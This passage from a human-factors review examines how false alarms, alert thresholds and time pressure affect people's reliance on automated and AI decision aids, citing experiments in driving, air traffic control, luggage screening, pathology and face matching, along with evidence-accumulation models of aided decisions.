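| Aid | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, lax threshold | 99 | 1 | 4,995 | 2% |
| Original, stricter threshold | 92 | 8 | 500 | 16% |
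| Original, strictest threshold | 81 | 19 | 100 | 45% |
| Better aid | 99 | 1 | 99 | 50% |

By the cost rule, the lax threshold is right if a miss is about 3,900 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio is plausible when a miss can kill someone and a false alarm wastes a few seconds. The designer can therefore follow the rule exactly and still produce an aid whose alerts are false 49 times out of 50, which gives people who use it every day good reason to stop responding.

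The rule overlooks this because it assumes that every true alert works. If people respond in time to only a fraction *R* of true alerts, an alert prevents less harm, and the condition for sounding becomes

*p > C_FA / (C_FA + R × C_miss)*

However, the response rate *R* itself depends on the threshold. Suppose people respond to every alert at the strictest threshold in the table but only to some at the lax one, and one miss is as bad as 3,900 false alarms. The strictest threshold is then better than the lax one if people respond to fewer than about 83% of alerts at the lax one. This calculation counts a late response as no response. Graded alerts, which become more urgent as the probability of danger rises, may ease the problem, but the designer still needs to know how much false alarms reduce *R*.

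### Whether false alarms make people stop responding

The laboratory evidence for the cry-wolf effect is fairly strong. In the gauge-monitoring experiment by Dixon and colleagues, false alarms made people less accurate as well as slower. Students whose aid was prone to false alarms had a d′ of 2.04 in detecting failures, compared with 3.03 for students with no aid. Those with the aid accepted about a third of its false alarms as genuine, so they were checking it, but not always successfully.

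A single false alarm can have a large effect if it comes first. Weibull, Norell and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, had 80 people drive on a simulated motorway. Three times, the car showed or played a request to make way for an emergency vehicle, about 18 seconds before the vehicle was due to pass. One of the three requests was false. Drivers whose first alert was true held up the first emergency vehicle by an average of 1.58 seconds. Those who had already had a false alert held it up by an average of 8.45 seconds, although they had had more practice with the system. At the third alert, after both groups had had one true and one false alert, the averages were 3.6 and 3.95 seconds, which were not significantly different. Early false alarms may therefore do more harm than later ones, which matters when an operator introduces a new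 aid. But these drivers were making way for someone else, and might respond differently to a danger to themselves.

*Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026) reports two experiments with dashcam footage. In the first, 46 drivers watched short clips that all contained a hazard and indicated as fast as possible whether it was on the left or the right. Three quick beeps accompanied 80% of the clips in one block of trials. Drivers located the hazard an average of 0.08 seconds after it appeared when the beeps began half a second before it, and 0.29 seconds after it appeared when they began at the same time. Even beeps that were a tenth of a second late were better than none. The earliest beeps reduced accuracy by about 3%. So people can use very short notice, and they tolerate errors in its timing.

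In the second experiment, half of the clips contained no hazard, and some of the beeps were false alarms. The beeps matched the clip in 80% of trials for one group and in 50% for the other. Neither group detected hazards faster or more accurately with the beeps than without them. Ignoring the 50% cue was sensible, because it sounded as often in safe clips as in hazardous ones, giving it a sensitivity of zero. The 80% cue was informative, but it could add little because the drivers were attentive and located about 93% of the hazards correctly. The experiment is consistent with the idea that false alarms make people disregard an aid, but it does not support the idea that compliance rises steadily with reliability.

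False alarms may not be the whole explanation, since hazards were also half as common as in the first experiment. Song and Wolfe suspect that the number of false alarms matters more than the rate. Their participants had at least 20 in a session, while participants in some driving studies that found no loss of compliance had eight or fewer. Song and Wolfe also cite simulator studies in which drivers braked sooner with imperfect warnings than with none. Drivers seem more forgiving of a false alarm when they can see why it sounded, for example because a pedestrian near the kerb might have stepped out.

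Field data from air traffic control are harder to reconcile with a general cry-wolf effect. US controllers have a conflict alert that flashes when two aircraft are on course to come too close. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks around 497 of these alerts at five facilities and found that 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones, no slower to respond and no more likely to let aircraft get too close. Controllers had often acted before the alert came.

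Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at US en route centres were nuisances (alerts that controllers did not need). *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that US controllers did not respond to most alerts. But a controller who has already dealt with a conflict, or can see that there is none, has no reason to respond, so a low response rate alone does not show a cry-wolf effect, in which false alarms make people less likely to comply.

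Wickens and colleagues may have found no harm because watching the traffic is a controller's main task, so the alert backs up a judgement the controller is already making. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) reports that the alert also covers the next two to three minutes, which leaves time to check it. By contrast, the drivers in Weibull's simulator could not tell 18 seconds in advance whether an ambulance was coming, and Dixon's students had to leave another task to read a difficult gauge. If this explanation is right, false alarms do most harm where people depend most on the alert. The controllers' results would then be weak evidence for a low threshold in a cockpit or a car, where the person may be looking elsewhere and have five seconds to respond. The comparison also covered only five facilities, so it could have missed a modest effect.

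### How unreliable an aid can be before it does harm

In 2007 Wickens and Dixon estimated the reliability below which an aid is worse than no aid. They defined reliability as the share of all cases the aid gets right:

*reliability = (hits + correct silences) / all cases*

One analysis scored 35 comparisons from 16 studies by whether people did significantly better or worse with an aid than without it. A straight line fitted to the scores against the aids' reliability crossed zero at 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.63 to 0.77. Below about 70% reliability, then, an aid was more likely to hurt performance than to help it.

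Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration with 34 comparisons from 12 studies. They measured the size of each difference, not only whether it was statistically significant. Their line crossed zero, where an aid neither helps nor harms, at a reliability of 0.65. This was close to the original estimate, but the confidence interval ran from 0.39 to 0.72, and reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation between results. All the results in which an aid did harm came from two studies by the same research group, using similar tasks, and without them there would have been no crossing point to estimate.

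A later experiment is consistent with a limit somewhere in this region. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley found that aids that were 85% and 96% reliable improved people's ability to detect signals, while a 60% reliable aid did not. The experiment does not show that a 60% reliable aid is worse than none.

The 70% figure is particularly misleading for rare dangers, because reliability also counts the times a device correctly stays silent. The aid in the earlier example is right in 95% of encounters even though 98% of its alerts are false, and a device that never sounds would be right in 99.9%. Rein and colleagues had this problem when they assessed an air traffic tool that predicts conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. The tool passed their 65% mark when they counted a large set of correct silences, but failed when they counted none. They looked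 for a minimum positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are correct) to use instead, but found no reliable relationship between that value and performance.

A universal minimum is also unlikely because the value of an aid depends on how well the person would do alone. Wiczorek and Meyer set the difficulty of their sorting task so that one aid was more sensitive than the students and the other less sensitive. The students should have followed the better aid and ignored the worse one, but they used the better aid too little and still made some use of the worse one. Telling them after each decision whether they had been right increased their use of the better aid but did not stop them using the worse one. To judge whether an aid is good enough, a buyer should therefore compare how well its intended users perform with and without it, at the false-alarm rate they will meet in service.

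## Predicting whether people in a hurry will follow the aid

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but delays the alert, so people have less time to judge it. They might follow the aid more because they cannot check it, or they might trust their own first impression instead. Many researchers assume that they follow it more. *Offloading Score* (2026), which proposes a measure of how much people rely on AI tools, cites "robust evidence" that time pressure increases reliance. It uses this assumption to test the measure, comparing people who had one hour for a programming task with people who had four.

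Experiments that varied the time allowed have less consistent results. Hurried people often agree with an aid more, but only in some experiments do they also accept more of its mistakes. Agreeing more can improve decisions if the aid performs better than a person who has to rush.

### Half the time to inspect a suitcase

Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray image of luggage. Some worked alone, and others had an aid of high or low reliability. When the aid's advice came before the inspection, the shorter limit reduced performance with or without an aid. When the advice came after the inspection but before the final decision, the shorter limit reduced performance only for people working alone. The shorter limit never improved overall performance, and people with an aid mostly did worse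 than the aid would have done alone.

Other researchers cite this study for opposite conclusions. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) cites it as a sign that time pressure may increase overreliance. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites it for reduced reliance in time-critical situations. A fall in accuracy doesn't show which conclusion is right, because hurried people may have accepted more bad advice or rejected more good advice.

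*Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, a later study by Rieger and Manzey, used mouse movements to measure how much of a simulated medical image people examined when searching for target letters. They searched less when they were hurried and when they had a highly reliable aid. Time pressure reduced the sensitivity of people working alone but not of people with the aid. The person and the aid together were always less sensitive than the aid by itself.

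*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) found that hurry did not make people depend more on the aid. Forty-five novices searched X-ray images for guns and knives. One group had 5 seconds per image and the other had 10. Everyone did half of the trials with an 85% reliable aid, which gave its verdict before the image appeared. Across both groups, accuracy was 88.3% without the aid and 86.3% with it. Hurried participants were less accurate (83.7% against 90.4%), and the aid did not detectably change that gap, though an experiment of this size could have missed a modest change.

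The researchers suggest that the time pressure was too mild to force people to depend on the aid. They add that participants were right not to depend on it much, because they were more accurate without it. This second explanation fits the group with 10 seconds better than the group with 5. When a person and an aid disagree about a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. If the person's accuracy is *a*, the aid's is *r* and their errors are independent, the chance that the aid is right is

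*r(1 − a) / [r(1 − a) + a(1 − r)]*

In a disagreement, the aid is more likely to be right than wrong if it is more accurate than the person. If each group's average accuracy is a fair guide to how well its members would do alone, the aid was right in about 38% of disagreements with the 10-second group, so people in that group should mostly have relied on their own judgment. It was right in about 52% of disagreements with the 5-second group, who had no strong reason to prefer either answer.

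The aid's "no threat" verdicts were also more reliable than its "threat" verdicts. In every 60 images, half of which contained a weapon, the aid gave eight false alarms and one miss, so "no threat" was right 22 times out of 23 and "threat" 29 times out of 37. Participants stopped searching safe bags sooner when they had the aid, which was sensible given how rarely "no threat" was wrong.

### More agreement without clearly more overreliance

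People may agree with an aid more often either because they have become easier to persuade or because their own answers have got worse, leaving more errors for a good aid to correct. In both cases, following the aid is overreliance only when the aid is wrong.

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) helps to separate these. In the experiment, 129 people saw pairs of unfamiliar faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. They said whether the two photographs showed the same person, saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system, and then gave a final answer without seeing the faces again. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time. The table's first and last columns of figures are calculated from the published averages.

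| Viewing time | Accuracy of first answer | Accuracy after seeing the verdict | Answers changed | Changes per 100 wrong first answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% | 48 |
| 5 s | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% | 49 |
| 10 s | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% | 46 |

People changed their answers significantly more often after 2 seconds than after 10. But their first answers after 2 seconds contained more mistakes, and the number of changes per 100 mistakes hardly varied. Most of the extra agreement therefore seems to come from worse first answers rather than a greater willingness to follow the system. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that hurried participants had more opportunity to change their answers.

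The system was wrong about two pairs at each viewing time. On those pairs, participants' accuracy fell by 44% of its starting value with 2 seconds to look, 45% with 5 and 31% with 10. The differences between viewing times were not statistically significant, but two wrong verdicts per person at each time are too few for a strong test. People with more time may still be better at spotting bad advice.

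Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 pathology experts, most of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's prediction. Half the images in each round had a 10-second countdown. The AI was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. With its help, the experts' average error fell from about 14.4 to 12.0 percentage points.

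The experts gave the AI's advice more weight when the countdown was running. The researchers scored this by comparing the final estimate, *F*, with the expert's first estimate, *I*, and the AI's prediction, *A*:

*weight = |F − I| / (|F − I| + |F − A|)*

An expert who keeps the first estimate scores 0, and one who adopts the AI's figure scores 1. The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. The score ignores the direction of a change, so an expert who first says 40%, sees a prediction of 60% and then says 30% scores 0.25 despite moving away from the AI. If hurried estimates vary more from one occasion to the next, some of the increase has nothing to do with the AI. In a regression analysis, which accounts for direction, the AI's prediction also had more weight with the countdown (0.48) than without it (0.41).

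To measure overreliance, the researchers used a cut-off of 25% tumour cells, which one kind of DNA test requires. They counted the cases in which an expert's unaided estimate was on the correct side of the cut-off but the expert then followed the AI to the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 aided estimates, or about 7%, and half of those cases came under time pressure. The AI led experts to the correct side in 29 cases, so at this cut-off it misled them more often than it corrected them. The 7% is a share of all aided estimates, including those where the AI was right, so the chance that an expert would accept a wrong prediction must be higher.

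The hurried mistakes were larger, with an average error of 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4 for the unhurried ones. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes overreliance more severe but not more frequent. However, there were only 19 cases on each side and the errors varied widely, so chance could explain the difference. The experts depended more on the AI under time pressure, but their confidence barely changed. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), which analyses the same experiment, reports confidence ratings of 3.65 out of 5 without the countdown and 3.63 with it.

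Some studies of time pressure do not measure whether people follow advice. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues (2010) had people match missiles to missions and changed the timing requirements towards the end. Participants then called on the automated planner significantly more often, but their problem-solving strategies did not change significantly. They may have used the extra calls to check their own plans.

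Salatino and colleagues asked 36 military cadets and officers to act as drone operators and decide within 4 or 15 seconds whether to attack. In half the conditions, an AI recommendation appeared after they had reviewed the scenario. Some scenarios were morally difficult because an attack would endanger civilians or infrastructure, while holding back might endanger allied troops. Participants attacked in 60% of these scenarios and in 96% of those that clearly justified an attack. The researchers reported no significant effect on the attack rate from anything other than the type of scenario.

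People felt less responsible when they had the AI and when they had less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, the average rating was 69 with the AI and 75 without it, and 71 with 4 seconds and 73 with 15. The researchers suggest that the effect of the time limit supports a link between time pressure and overreliance, but people can feel less responsible without following the AI more often. The attack rate also cannot show whether time pressure made people follow the AI more often, because the rate could stay the same if they followed more of its advice both to attack and to hold fire.

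### An experiment in which overreliance rose

The clearest increase came from a series of logic puzzles in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024). Participants prescribed medicines to imaginary sick aliens by applying a set of rules to their symptoms. The best medicine scored 1, a correct but second-best one 0.5, and a wrong one 0. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one about 20%, and a wrong one about 20%, for an average score of 0.70. Overreliance meant choosing the AI's medicine when it was not the best one.

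The first experiment, with 159 people, alternated between five-minute blocks with and without an on-screen timer. When the advice came with the puzzle, participants followed 51% of the inferior recommendations without the timer and 56% with it, not a significant difference. But people who had worked against the timer kept much of their faster pace after it disappeared, so the blocks without it did not fairly represent unhurried behaviour.

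The second experiment avoided this problem by assigning each of 316 people to work either with or without the timer throughout. "Mixed" in the table means that whether people got help, and which kind, varied at random from puzzle to puzzle.

| Help from the AI | Score, no timer | Score, timer | Overreliance, no timer | Overreliance, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.51 | – | – |
| Advice with the puzzle | 0.77 | 0.74 | 41% | 59% |
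| Advice after a first answer | 0.79 | 0.76 | 36% | 44% |
| Mixed | 0.73 | 0.73 | 50% | 44% |

Overreliance rose by 18 percentage points when the advice came with the puzzle, but the aid also became more valuable. It raised the average score by 0.11 without the timer and by 0.23 with it, because people working alone did much worse in a hurry. Some of the overreliance was fairly harmless, since a participant who accepted a second-best medicine still earned half a point and could move on to the next patient sooner. In a cockpit or a car, a second-best manoeuvre may be anything from adequate to fatal, so the same rate of overreliance could do far more harm.

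In Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants assigned uninhabited vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting automated advice. According to Salatino and colleagues' summary of the results, participants who had 12 seconds detected fewer of the aid's errors than those who had 25.

### Rushing the first look or the final decision

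Whether people see the advice before or after forming their own opinion explains some of the disagreement between these experiments. People who form an opinion first can compare the advice with it, and in the puzzle experiment the timer increased their overreliance less than it did for others. In Rieger and Manzey's first luggage study, too, the aid protected people from the effects of hurry only when its advice came after their own inspection.

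However, having people give their own answer before they see the advice takes time. In the second puzzle experiment, participants under the timer took an average of 55 seconds when they had to answer first, and 41 seconds when the advice came with the puzzle. A pilot has five seconds to respond to a resolution advisory, which is too short for such a delay.

People also need time to make the final decision. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separately varied how long people had to study a problem alone and how long they had to reconsider after seeing an AI's suggestion. The tasks were spatial reasoning and estimating the number of items present. People tended to keep their first answer, but they were more likely to follow the AI when they had more time to reconsider. The effect of having less time to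 study the problem alone depended on the task.

This is the reverse of the usual assumption, at least for the last part of the decision. If the advice arrives when people have already made up their minds, hurry can leave them too little time to change a wrong first answer. Hurry before the advice arrives weakens the person's own answer. In the face experiment, only the first look was short and participants could take as long as they liked to answer, so the results are weak evidence about rushed final decisions.

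### When the pair does worse than the aid alone

In several of these experiments, the person would have done better by accepting everything the aid recommended. This follows from simple accounting:

*pair's accuracy = aid's accuracy − correct advice rejected + wrong advice corrected*

The last two terms are shares of all cases. In the face experiment, the system alone was right in 92.3% of cases and the pair in 78.9%, so participants must have rejected correct verdicts in at least 13.4% of cases. Correcting every one of the system's mistakes would have added only 7.7 percentage points, so rejecting correct verdicts in more than 7.7% of cases was enough to make the pair less accurate than the system alone.

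The same thing happens when the situation develops as the person watches. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, people with an automated aid did better than people without one but worse than the aid alone. When they abruptly lost the aid, they showed little evidence of having learned to do the task themselves.

A weaker aid leaves more mistakes for people to correct. When advice was shown alongside the puzzle, participants under the timer scored 0.74, slightly more than the AI's 0.70. People with the 85% reliable luggage aid were also slightly more accurate than the aid, at 86.3%, though they would have done even better without it. A buyer therefore needs to know how the aid performs alone, as well as how users perform with and without it.

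Time pressure sometimes improves people's performance with a reliable aid by making them less likely to ignore it. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes an experiment by Rice and Keller (2009) with a highly reliable aid. Participants who had enough time often ignored the aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, they complied more and did as well as the aid or better. Related work with a simulated drone found that the same increase in dependence harmed performance when the aid was unreliable.

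Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey point out that Rice and colleagues used much stronger time pressure than their own 5-second limit. The difficulty of the task probably matters too. When Hua and colleagues first ran their experiment with an easier set of faces, the results followed a similar pattern but were not significant, which they attribute to participants doing so well without help. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that people sought more help from an aid in difficult tasks and were more influenced by it, even though an unreliable aid could then hinder them.

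*Transparent systems, opaque results* describes a model in which dependence on an aid varies with its reliability, the difficulty of the problem, how well people can understand what the aid is doing, and whether it recommends an action or only describes the situation. The model does not list time as a factor, but a shorter limit makes most problems harder. That would explain why a 5-second limit made little difference to dependence on a mediocre aid in an easy luggage task, while stronger pressure increased dependence elsewhere. It would also mean that a designer cannot predict the effect of a time limit from the number of seconds alone.

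### Some people overrely more than others

People differ widely in how often they follow an aid, which averages don't show. Swaroop and colleagues split their participants into two equal groups by how often they followed inferior recommendations. In the second experiment, a person's group in the first ten minutes predicted their group in the last ten, with or without the timer. The published statistics imply that about two-thirds of people stayed in the same group, compared with the half expected by chance. This indicates a real habit, but one too weak to label a person after ten minutes.

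Participants who overrelied less outscored both the unaided group and the AI alone, while those who overrelied more did not do so consistently. The comparison is partly circular, because people who accept less bad advice tend to score better. The researchers therefore also grouped people by their behaviour in the first half and compared their scores in the second half, and the pattern mostly held.

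The two groups seem to need different help. On hard puzzles under the timer, people who overrelied more scored 55% when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. People who overrelied less did about as well either way and were faster when the advice came first. This analysis was exploratory, and an organisation would need to confirm the result for its own task before giving people different versions of an aid.

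Testing people without time pressure may fail to identify those who will overrely on the aid when they are in a hurry. In the first puzzle experiment, people's behaviour in the opening block predicted their group in the remaining blocks only when that block was timed. The untimed comparison included only 41 people, so it could have missed a weaker relationship. Scores on short personality questionnaires did not correlate significantly with overreliance either.

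Experience may make people depend less on the aid. Among the pathologists, the weight given to the AI fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-level scale of professional experience. It was also slightly lower when experts had been more confident in their unaided estimates. Experts gave the AI more weight when they were more confident during the aided round, but it is unclear which caused which, since seeing the AI agree could make an expert more confident.

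A person's confidence can also vary from case to case. When participants in the face experiment had guessed at first, they switched to the system's answer on 30% of the pairs it got right and 33% of those it got wrong. When they had said "definitely", they switched on 6.7% of each. They switched more often when they were less sure, but they showed little ability to tell good advice from bad.

### Limits of seconds and feelings of hurry

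Time pressure varied widely across these studies. In the hurried conditions, the luggage screeners and drone operators had about 4 to 5 seconds to decide, while the people managing uninhabited vehicles had 12. The pathologists had a 10-second countdown that restricted what they could do once it ended. The alien puzzles had a recommended limit of 60 seconds, after which the timer turned red but participants could carry on. That experiment is evidence about people who feel hurried, so a designer can't use its 18-point rise in overreliance to predict what people will do when they have only five seconds.

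The more recent experiments with limits of 10 seconds or less did not clearly find that people accepted more wrong advice under time pressure. The pathologists followed wrong advice equally often with and without the countdown, and the luggage screeners who had 5 seconds did not depend more on their aid. But Rice and colleagues found that people depended more on the aid under stronger time pressure, and several of the newer studies gave people too few wrong recommendations to rule out an increase.

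Real deadlines may also feel different from a countdown. Pathologists usually hurry because they have many specimens to examine, as Rosbach and colleagues note, so a clinician may save time on one case to spend it on another, which a driver about to hit a stationary lorry cannot do. The driver also gets the alert unexpectedly, whereas the luggage screeners saw the aid's result for 120 images in a row and had plenty of chances to learn how far to trust it.

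## What advice does to thinking in the last seconds before a choice

Drivers can wrongly agree with an aid for different reasons. One may lean towards the aid's answer before looking at the road. Another may look, but take longer to register whatever contradicts the aid. A third may act on the advice without looking at all. Hurry makes some of these much more dangerous than others, so psychologists try to tell them apart by fitting mathematical models to people's answers and response times together.

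### Evidence that builds up to a boundary

Evidence-accumulation models treat a quick decision as the gathering of unreliable evidence. In the best-known version for two options, the drift-diffusion model, a running total starts between two boundaries, one for each answer. Each new piece of evidence moves the total up or down. On average it moves towards the correct boundary, at a rate called the drift, but noise can push it the other way. The person answers when the total reaches a boundary, and makes an error if it reaches the wrong one first. The model adds a separate amount of time for seeing the display and moving a hand.

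When people hurry, the boundaries move closer together, so the total evidence reaches one sooner but the noise has less time to average out. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, explain that no other procedure decides faster on average at a given level of accuracy. Someone who already decides this efficiently can therefore speed up only by making more errors or by getting information from another source, such as an aid.

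Advice can shift the starting point of a decision towards the recommended answer, so that the person needs less evidence to choose it. It can also change how fast evidence builds up. Advice can itself count as evidence and, if it is strong enough, trigger the response before the person has taken in anything else.

### How wrong advice affects a hurried person

Suppose the drift is 1 and the noise also has a size of 1. The correct boundary is at *z*, the wrong one is at −*z*, and the total starts at *x₀*. For these values, the formula in Srivastava, Holmes and Simen (2016), *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes*, becomes

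*P(error) = (e^(−2x₀) − e^(−2z)) / (e^(2z) − e^(−2z))*

Without advice, the total starts at 0, midway between the boundaries. It starts at −0.3 after wrong advice and at 0.3 after correct advice. The boundaries are 2 apart for a patient person (*z* = 1) and 1 apart for a hurried one (*z* = 0.5). Times are in arbitrary units.

| Advice | Errors, patient | Average time, patient | Errors, hurried | Average time, hurried |
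|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 0.76 | 27% | 0.23 |
| Wrong | 23% | 0.83 | 62% | 0.18 |
| Correct | 6% | 0.59 | 8% | 0.12 |

Wrong advice raises the patient person's error rate by 11 percentage points and the hurried person's by 35. It slows the patient person a little, because the total usually still reaches the correct boundary but has further to go. It speeds up the hurried person, because the total usually ends at the wrong boundary, which is nearby.

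In this example, hurry increases the benefit of correct advice as well as the harm of wrong advice. With an aid that is right 90% of the time, a hurried person would make errors in about 13% of cases, half as many as without the aid, though nearly half of the remaining errors would come when the aid was wrong. At either boundary setting, the aid reduces errors overall if it is right more than about 65% of the time.

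These results assume that advice causes the same shift in both people. A shift of 0.3 takes the patient person 30% of the way to the wrong boundary and the hurried person 60%. If the hurried person's shift were also 30% of the way, or 0.15, wrong advice would lead them to err 42% of the time instead of 62%.

The result also depends on how the advice affects the decision. If wrong advice slowed the drift from 1 to 0.6 without moving the starting point, the patient person would again make 23% errors, but the hurried person would make only 35%. A designer who tested the aid on unhurried people and recorded only their errors could not tell which error rate to expect from hurried people in an emergency.

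### What Loft's group found in aided conflict detection

Shayne Loft, a psychologist at the University of Western Australia, and his collaborators have fitted such models to a simplified air traffic control task. In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues had 24 people each judge 2,400 pairs of aircraft. Participants had eight seconds per pair to say whether the aircraft would come too close. For half of the pairs, they had an aid that was right 90% of the time. The researchers warned them that accepting wrong advice would count against them substantially more than rejecting correct advice.

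Participants were right 89% of the time without the aid, 94% with correct advice and 73% with wrong advice. Accuracy with the aid works out to about 92% overall, slightly better than either the person or the aid alone. Correct advice hardly changed how long correct answers took. When people answered correctly despite wrong advice, they took an average of 2.48 seconds, compared with 2.02 seconds for matching pairs without the aid.

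The researchers used a model in which each answer has its own running total of evidence, and the first total to reach its threshold determines the choice. This let them separate two effects that the drift-diffusion model combines. Advice can make evidence build up faster for the recommended answer (excitation) or more slowly for the opposite answer (inhibition). They found both effects, but inhibition was much larger and accounted for most of the benefit of correct advice and most of the harm from wrong advice. Thresholds barely changed. They also tested a version in which advice gave an initial jump in evidence, much like the shifted start in the example above, and found no support for it.

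Inhibition alone cannot produce an answer, because the person still needs some evidence from the aircraft. Strickland and colleagues suggest that this need for evidence let participants benefit from the aid without depending on it completely. It only partly protected them from wrong advice, and the people who gained most from correct advice also tended to lose most from wrong advice (a correlation of 0.79).

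Because people responded more slowly to wrong advice, the researchers caution against imperfect aids where time pressure is high. Half a second is a tenth of the time a pilot has to respond to a TCAS resolution advisory. But participants usually answered in about two seconds of the eight allowed and almost never missed the deadline, so the experiment did not test what happens when time runs short. The penalty for accepting wrong advice may also have made them more careful than people usually are.

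Advice affected decisions differently when the aid was more reliable. *Automated decision aids* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2022) compared aids that were right 75% and 95% of the time. People mostly treated the less reliable aid as an adviser, and its advice added little direct evidence for the answer it recommended. Advice from the 95% reliable aid fed directly into the decision, more so among people who said they trusted it more. A later tutorial, *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2026), concludes that people rely largely on inhibition when the aid is no better than they are, and start to use excitation when it is better.

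A very reliable aid therefore brings people closer to responding to the advice alone. This makes sense while the aid is right, but it also makes people less likely to resist its rare errors. The results don't show that anyone stopped looking at the aircraft altogether.

### Evidence for a shifted starting point

Other experiments do suggest that advice shifts the starting point. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 92 online participants saw X-rays with advice on whether a bone was broken, and pressed a key to agree or disagree. The advice was right about 60% to 67% of the time. The researchers presented it as coming from an AI in one block of trials and from people in the other.

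Van Maanen and colleagues conclude that participants began closer to agreeing with the advice than to disagreeing. Participants also needed slightly more evidence before responding to AI advice and took 47 to 90 milliseconds longer to respond, but the source of the advice did not affect how fast they accumulated evidence.

This evidence for a shifted start is weaker than it appears. In the preferred models, the distance from the start to each threshold could differ between right and wrong advice, although participants could not know whether the advice was right before they examined the image. In the second experiment, when the advice was right, the estimated distance was longer for agreeing than for disagreeing, which is the opposite of what a bias towards agreement would produce. The experiments also had no condition without advice, so they could not measure the inhibition that Loft's group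 found.

The timing of advice may also matter. In *Oscillatory signatures of monitoring and anticipatory strategies for probabilistic vs deterministic cues*, before each image appeared, 54 people saw a symbol indicating how likely a target was. The more predictive the symbol, the further it shifted their starting point. The symbols gave probabilities rather than recommendations, but they came before any other evidence, whereas Loft's participants saw the advice and the aircraft together. An aid that gives advice before the person can see the hazard may therefore be more likely to shift their starting point.

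*Under Pressure* (van Rossum, 2025), a Utrecht master's thesis, reports that advice mainly shifted the starting point and that people leaned further towards agreeing with the advice under time pressure. It is student work with 74 participants, so it deserves little weight until someone repeats it.

*Knowing When to Move* (2026), a review of 28 publications that apply these models to road users, warns that when researchers estimate the drift, the boundaries, the starting point and the time for seeing and moving, a change in one estimate can offset a change in another. A good fit is therefore limited evidence that people's minds work the way the model does.

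### Advice as an anchor

It is less clear how much thinking the advice replaces. It may act as an anchor, so that people start from the aid's answer, look for reasons to move away from it, and stop as soon as their answer seems good enough. If so, people with less time would move less and accept more bad advice.

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, describe anchoring as giving the advice too much weight. In a simplified form of their model, a person compares the odds from their own evidence with

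*(odds that the advice is right)^β*

Someone who weighs the advice correctly has a *β* of 1. If an aid is right 80% of the time, its advice carries odds of 4 to 1, so a person whose own evidence points the other way at 6 to 1 should reject it. A person with a *β* of 1.5 treats the advice as if its odds were 8 to 1 and wrongly accepts it. But following wrong advice doesn't prove anchoring, because a person whose own evidence is only 3 to 1 against the advice should accept it, even if it later proves wrong.

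In the team's first experiment, 47 people had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student to predict whether the student would pass a course, and they could see an AI's prediction. The researchers had reversed eight of the AI's correct predictions. Participants rejected 48% of these when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. They disagreed with about 10% of the other predictions at every time limit, so extra time did not just make people disagree more overall. Each extra second increased rejection of the reversed predictions by an estimated 1 percentage point or so, but with so few people the effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.1 to 1.8 points.

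A second experiment, with 479 people, gave less support to the idea that more time removes the anchoring effect. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, people working alone for 25 seconds were right 61.8% of the time. People who saw its prediction and also had 25 seconds were right 37.5% of the time, hardly better than the 36.4% of those who had about 18 seconds. Accuracy rose to 43.8% in a group that also learned that the AI's confidence was low.

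The group with only 10 seconds for the AI's high-confidence predictions agreed with them less often than groups that averaged 17.5 seconds (84% against about 88%). If time pressure strengthens anchoring, this group should have agreed more often. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that it had come to distrust the AI. The experiments are good evidence that advice pulls people towards wrong answers, but the evidence that a few more seconds would prevent this is mixed.

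### Experts who recognise the situation

The other interpretation is based on how experienced people decide without an aid. In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein interviewed fire commanders about their decisions at fires. They rarely described comparing options. Instead, they recognised the situation as a familiar type, and a workable action came to mind. If they had time, they imagined carrying out the action and changed it if they foresaw a problem. Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making.

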